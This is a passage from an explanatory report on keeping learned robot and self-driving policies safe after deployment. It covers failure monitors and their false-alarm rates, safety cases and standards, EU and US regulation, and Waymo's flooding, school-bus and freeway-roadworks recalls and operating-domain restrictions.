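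Sentinel detects failures as they occur but does not predict them, a limitation that Agia and colleagues stated and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) repeats. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to predict failures. One network estimates the current risk from camera images, and another forecasts how the scene's features will change if the robot carries out its proposed action. They report a good balance between accuracy and early warning in simulation and on real robots. The forecast comes from a learned model, so it could share the policy's false symmetry, as a learned simulator could.

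*VLA-FAIL* (2026) detects failures by comparing overlapping plans and measuring how far the policy's features lie from its training data. It needs neither recorded failures nor an extra model. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses a conformal threshold to find anomalies and then a vision-language model to discard the harmless ones. This filter could keep a new lamp from halting the robot, but it could also discard a correct alarm if the danger, such as a slight slope, looks harmless.

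### How many alarms are right

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if departures from the valid regime are rare. Suppose that 1 trip in 1,000 leaves the regime, and that a monitor detects 95% of these trips and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In 100,000 trips:

| | Trips | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the valid regime | 100 | 95 |
| Stay inside it | 99,900 | 999 |
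| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, and a conformal guarantee at that level would need more than 1,000 calibration trips.

Laboratory tests usually include many failures, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be when failures are rare. In Sentinel's chair-pushing test, half of the runs failed, and 10 of the 11 alarms were correct. If only one run in 1,000 failed and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about 1% of alarms would be correct.

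An engineer could choose to respond only when two monitors agree. If both have the rates in the table and their errors are independent, the pair detects about 90% of departures, and about 90% of its alarms are correct. But two monitors that read the same features are unlikely to have independent errors, so they may raise false alarms together and miss the same changes. A camera-based monitor and a tilt sensor are more likely to make different mistakes, but the pair can catch only departures that both can sense.

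A monitor can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. With 999 false alarms for every 95 correct ones, responding to each alarm is worthwhile if the benefit of preventing a failure is more than about 10.5 times the harm of an unnecessary response. Slowing down for a few seconds could easily meet that condition, but calling out a technician might not. Operators who find nothing wrong about ten times out of eleven may also stop checking.

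### A car that detected a flood and drove on

An alarm also has to lead to the right action. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's recall filing, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. The filing, which covers 3,791 driving systems, states that a car may "slow but not stop" after detecting such water on a higher-speed road. It does not mention a learned symmetry, so the case is evidence only about responses to a detected hazard.

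NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo dated 11 May, describes software that may let a car slow and then drive into standing water. On Waymo's account, the car had detected the water, so a better detector would not have fixed the defect. The letter leaves out the detection, and someone who read only the letter could conclude that the car had missed the flood and recommend a better detector.

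Waymo gives no cause in the filing. One possible cause is uncertainty in the software's estimate of the water's depth. Most standing water is shallow, and a needless stop on a 40 mph road is also risky. Suppose entering deep water is 50 times as harmful as stopping unnecessarily. The car should then stop whenever the chance of deep water is above about 2%. If the software was set to stop only at a much higher probability, the fault was in the decision rule, not the sensing.

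On the day of the event, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could operate, using weather-related controls and changes to its maps. The restriction keeps cars away from roads likely to flood, so it doesn't depend on how a car responds once it reaches the water. Its drawback is lost service on days when the roads stay dry. The final remedy was still under development when the regulator wrote its letter.

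The detection rates reported for robot monitors don't measure whether the robot responds in time after the alarm. If a monitor detects 95% of departures from the valid regime and the fallback handles 60% of those in time, the system handles only 57% overall. An engineer can measure the fallback's success rate separately, for example by deliberately triggering an autonomous car's alarm on a test track and checking whether the car stops before a marked line.

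## Building the safety case and keeping it true after release

Tests, filters and monitors each support only part of the decision to deploy a robot. A safety case connects them by stating what the designer claims, why the evidence supports the claim, and what would show that the claim is no longer true. A designer who relies on a symmetry can state it as a separate claim, which makes any missing evidence easy to see.

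### A written claim for the box-pushing robot

Suppose the arm pushes a box steadily to within 3 cm of the table's edge, and a camera corrects the push every 0.3 seconds. A push too strong by 5% of the box's weight moves the box about 2.2 cm further than planned before the next correction. The engineer therefore needs to show that the push is never wrong by more than 5% of the box's weight, in any direction.

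The error in an untested direction has three parts that can add up, so the engineer divides the 5% among them: 2% for the model's ordinary error in the directions it trained on, 1% for its inconsistency when the scene turns, and 2% for the task's own departure from the symmetry.

| Part of the case | For the box-pushing robot |
|---|---|
| Claim | In every direction, the push is within 5% of the box's weight of the correct push |
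| Valid regime | Steady pushes of the tested boxes on one uniform tabletop, level to within 0.5 degrees, with rotations about the vertical axis only |
| Evidence | Measured accuracy on northward pushes, measured equivariance error, and forces measured in eight directions on the customer's table |
| Assumption to monitor | The table stays level and its surface stays the same |
| Defeating observation | A tilt sensor on the table reads more than 0.4 degrees, or the last 12 pushes in any one direction are off by more than 4% on average |
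| Action | The arm makes no further pushes until an engineer has levelled the table and repeated the measurements |

A designer who over-trusts the symmetry has evidence for the first two parts of the error but none for the third. To measure the third, the engineer could make 12 pushes in each of eight directions and accept the table if, for every pair of directions, the 90% confidence interval for the difference in required force lies within 2% of the box's weight. If each force reading has a typical random error of 1% of the weight, a perfectly level and uniform table would pass more than 95% of the time. Four directions would not be enough, because a grain running diagonally across the surface would resist pushes to the north, south, east and west equally. Extending the result to directions between the eight also assumes that the required force changes smoothly with the direction of the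 push.

The tilt alarm is set below the 0.5-degree limit to allow for a sensor error of 0.1 degrees. If somebody moves the table and the sensor reads 0.7 degrees, the claim is defeated even if every push so far has succeeded. The tilt also undermines the evidence for letting the arm carry on pushing north, the direction in its training data, because the engineer recorded those pushes on a level table.

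### What the guidance asks for

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, known as AMLAS, in 2021. This free guidance, which is not a standard, has six stages, from defining what the learned component must do to deploying it, with a template argument for each. Under AMLAS, training data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. AMLAS treats augmentation as one way to produce data, so an engineer who rotates recorded pushes should have to justify the accuracy of the rotated labels.

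UL 4600 (third edition, March 2023), a safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe particular tests or pass marks. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to claims in the case. The tilt reading, with its 0.4-degree limit, would be one.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that road vehicles cause when no part has broken. Engineers who follow it look for *triggering conditions*, features of a situation that expose a weakness in the design, and keep looking after release. A slope would be a triggering condition for the box-pusher if the standard covered robot arms. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including an assurance argument and checks on data sets. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue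 faster than a full standard but must later confirm, convert or withdraw.

In March 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published the second issue of its machine-learning guidance, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Developers who follow it define an operational design domain for the learned component as well as for the whole system, and provide evidence that the data cover it. EASA opened a consultation on a formal regulatory proposal in November 2025.

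None of the five appears to make invariance or equivariance a separate main requirement. They address data coverage, robustness and the operating domain, and an engineer who read them carelessly could meet all three requirements while relying on a false symmetry. Rotated pictures of the table would cover every heading, the model would respond consistently to them, and a domain that allowed tables sloping up to 5 degrees would include the customer's table. The guidance allows a claim about the symmetry itself, but the engineer has to know to add it.

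### The law in brief

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use representative data, show that their systems are robust and monitor them after sale. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has delayed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

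The Machinery Regulation applies sooner, from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess machinery in which a self-evolving, machine-learning component performs a safety function. How far the AI Act applies to a factory robot depends on whether the learned component performs a safety function and on which requirements the amended Act leaves to machinery law. Road vehicles come mainly under separate approval rules.

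The United States does not generally require federal approval of self-driving software before release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and must recall them if they find a safety defect. States can also require permits, and the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced stricter permit rules in April 2026.

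Federal investigators can still demand much of what a safety case would contain. After a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, NHTSA asked the company in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) for its operating domain in each area, its tests and metrics, how it monitors obedience to school-bus signals, what leads it to restrict or ground the fleet, and how many stopped school buses each car had encountered. Waymo can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day if it doesn't answer fully.

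Two series of Waymo incidents show how hard it is to keep such claims true. Nobody has shown that a learned symmetry caused either series, so they are evidence only about fixes and restrictions.

### School buses: a fix for one cause

Waymo traced the school-bus violations to an interaction between two parts of its software. A long-standing feature moved its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended. The software then began to treat cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the cars drove on.

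The feature that moved the cars had not changed, so earlier tests of it would have given no warning. A change to one component can therefore invalidate evidence about another, so a safety case has to record which software version each piece of evidence came from. For the box-pusher, a new release would invalidate the measurements of the model's accuracy and consistency, but the force measurements would still be valid for the table.

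Waymo found the first known event, on 22 September, through its own field monitoring. On 30 October it decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule. After validation that it called successful, it updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the cars now performed better than human drivers in these situations.

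The Austin school district disagreed. It had documented 19 violations, and Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the district about its software updates. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some of the cars may not have received it yet. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports another violation on 1 December, which is stronger evidence because the update was complete by then. Waymo filed the recall nine days later and listed the remedy as already applied. The district's count had reached 23 by late January (Education Week, 2026).

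One later case shows how a fix can work as intended without removing the hazard. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that met a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026:

1. The car stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. It asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals.
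3. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No".
4. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

The defect named in the recall may have played no part here, since the car did not decide on its own that it was in the way and requested remote assistance before it moved. But to protect a child crossing the road, the car must stay stopped, whatever might make it move. Waymo's remedy addressed one cause, and validating it against that cause could not show that the car would stay stopped in other cases. NHTSA had already asked in early December about the role of remote assistance at school buses.

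On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to assess whether the update was an adequate remedy (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*) and to find out what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents reported during its investigation had happened after 17 November 2025.

The majority shows that the violations continued after the update, but the update may still have reduced their rate. The first known event came eight weeks before the update was completed, and the query came about fifty weeks after. If 9 of 20 incidents fell in the first period and 11 in the second, the weekly rate dropped by about 80%, or somewhat less after allowing for school holidays. If the fleet also grew, the improvement per encounter would be greater, but unreported violations could hide a worse record. An engineer can't settle the question without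 knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met, a number NHTSA requested.

### Closed freeway lanes: the same hazard by another route

The second series began in Phoenix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway roadworks, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones from the adjacent lane. The software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

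Responding better to ramp closures would not necessarily stop a car already on the freeway from driving between cones. As with the school buses, the improvement did not address every way the car could reach the hazard.

On 8 June, Waymo decided to issue a recall. In an amended report submitted to NHTSA on 2 July, it said the updated software recognises roadworks better, gives them a higher priority than other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in roadworks. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ability to help. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

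The incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers, summarising the next recall filing, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo narrowed its operating scope on 6 November, but three more incidents followed on 9 November.

If the October incidents were the first since June, freeway service had run for 14 weeks without one. A fleet that entered a closed lane once every eight weeks on average would still have a 17% chance of going that long without an incident. Conditions had also changed. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo extended freeway service to Austin in September. Validation has to count encounters with closed lanes, including kinds of closure that the fix was not designed around, because weeks of ordinary freeway driving provide little evidence of how the cars handle closures.

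Counting cars also overstates how many separate tests the fleet has failed. The thirteen entries in April and May happened on only three dates. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so an engineer should count closures as well as cars when measuring the problem and when claiming a fix works.

On 11 November, after two of the November incidents, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates the first incident to 5 November, when three cars entered roadworks on US Route 101, and the second to 6 November, when a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department noted that the incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures.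 The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other freeway situations.

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in every market. It filed the second recall, for 4,488 vehicles, on 19 November, the same day as the recall over an officer's hand signals. The software remedy is still in development, so for now Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways.

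### Restricting the operating domain as a remedy

Keeping a system away from a hazard can be faster than teaching it to handle one. After the flooded-road recall, NHTSA recorded Waymo's restriction as an interim remedy but required the company to describe a final one. A restriction changes the claim in the safety case, for example from "the car handles closed lanes" to "the car does not encounter closed lanes", and the new claim also needs evidence.

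The evidence depends on what the system must know to obey the restriction:

| Restriction | What the system must know | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No freeways | Its position on a map | Little, if the map is right |
| No freeways with planned roadworks | Its position and a current list of closures | Unplanned closures and moving police roadblocks |
| No closed lanes | Whether the lane ahead is closed | The car may fail to recognise the closure, as before |
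| No rides near schools at pick-up and drop-off times | Its position, the time and the school calendar | Buses elsewhere on their routes |
| Level tables only, for the box-pusher | The table's tilt | A camera alone cannot detect the tilt |

A restriction is weak if a car needs the ability that failed to obey it. The three incidents on 9 November show that the scope Waymo set on 6 November did not keep its cars out of closed lanes. Either the permitted roads still included closures, or the cars went outside that scope. A complete freeway ban avoids this problem because a car can identify freeways from its map without recognising cones.

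The Austin school district had requested a simple restriction of this kind, asking Waymo to stop operating during pick-up and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email of 24 November, Tanya Topka of NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had done so. Education Week reports that the district repeated its request in January. Waymo would have lost rides at busy times, but the restriction would also have guarded against causes of failure that nobody had yet identified, including a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

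Restrictions can also move risk elsewhere. A car barred from the freeway may take city streets instead, where it meets more pedestrians and school buses. The engineer has to compare the risk of the whole trip with and without the restriction.

Lifting a restriction requires new evidence, and a system that stays away from a hazard gathers none. Waymo says it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who can intervene if a car heads for a closed lane. To show with 95% confidence that the software fails at fewer than 1 in 200 closures, Waymo would need about 600 independent encounters without a failure. It could stage some of them if the staged closures varied as much as real ones. It would have to count every intervention that kept a car out of a closed lane as a failure.

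### Waymo's reply and the comparison with human drivers

Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and it is working with California officials to resume service. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) quotes the company calling them "largely isolated incidents". It also reports Waymo's claim that its driverless cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human-driven vehicles, and its earlier claim of an 82% reduction in injury-causing crashes. Waymo says its human benchmarks are statistically comparable, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

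Independent assessments support part of this. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. If the cars drove four times as far and had three times as many crashes, for example, the rate would fall by a quarter. But a falling rate compares Waymo with its own past, not with human drivers, so it does not confirm the 95% figure. Understanding AI's review of Waymo crashes looked at fault and did not calculate a human benchmark either.

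Crash rates also leave out almost all of both series, because they don't count a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything. None of the eleven autumn entries caused a collision, but even if they were independent, that would be compatible with a collision in up to 24% of entries. A low crash rate on ordinary streets doesn't reduce that risk to roadworks crews.

Human drivers are a poor benchmark for behaviour around school buses. At the stop in Austin that the NTSB described, five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was stopped and one behind it when it drove on. Waymo could plausibly be right that its cars obey school bus laws more often than people do, but Texas law requires every driver to stop, and the school district judged the cars by that rule. In CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025), Robert Sumwalt, a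 former NTSB chair, argued that self-driving cars should be held to a higher standard than people. Crash data cannot settle that question, because it is a judgement about acceptable risk. A safety case has to state which standard it uses, since a record that supports the claim "safer than human drivers" could still disprove "stays stopped for a school bus".
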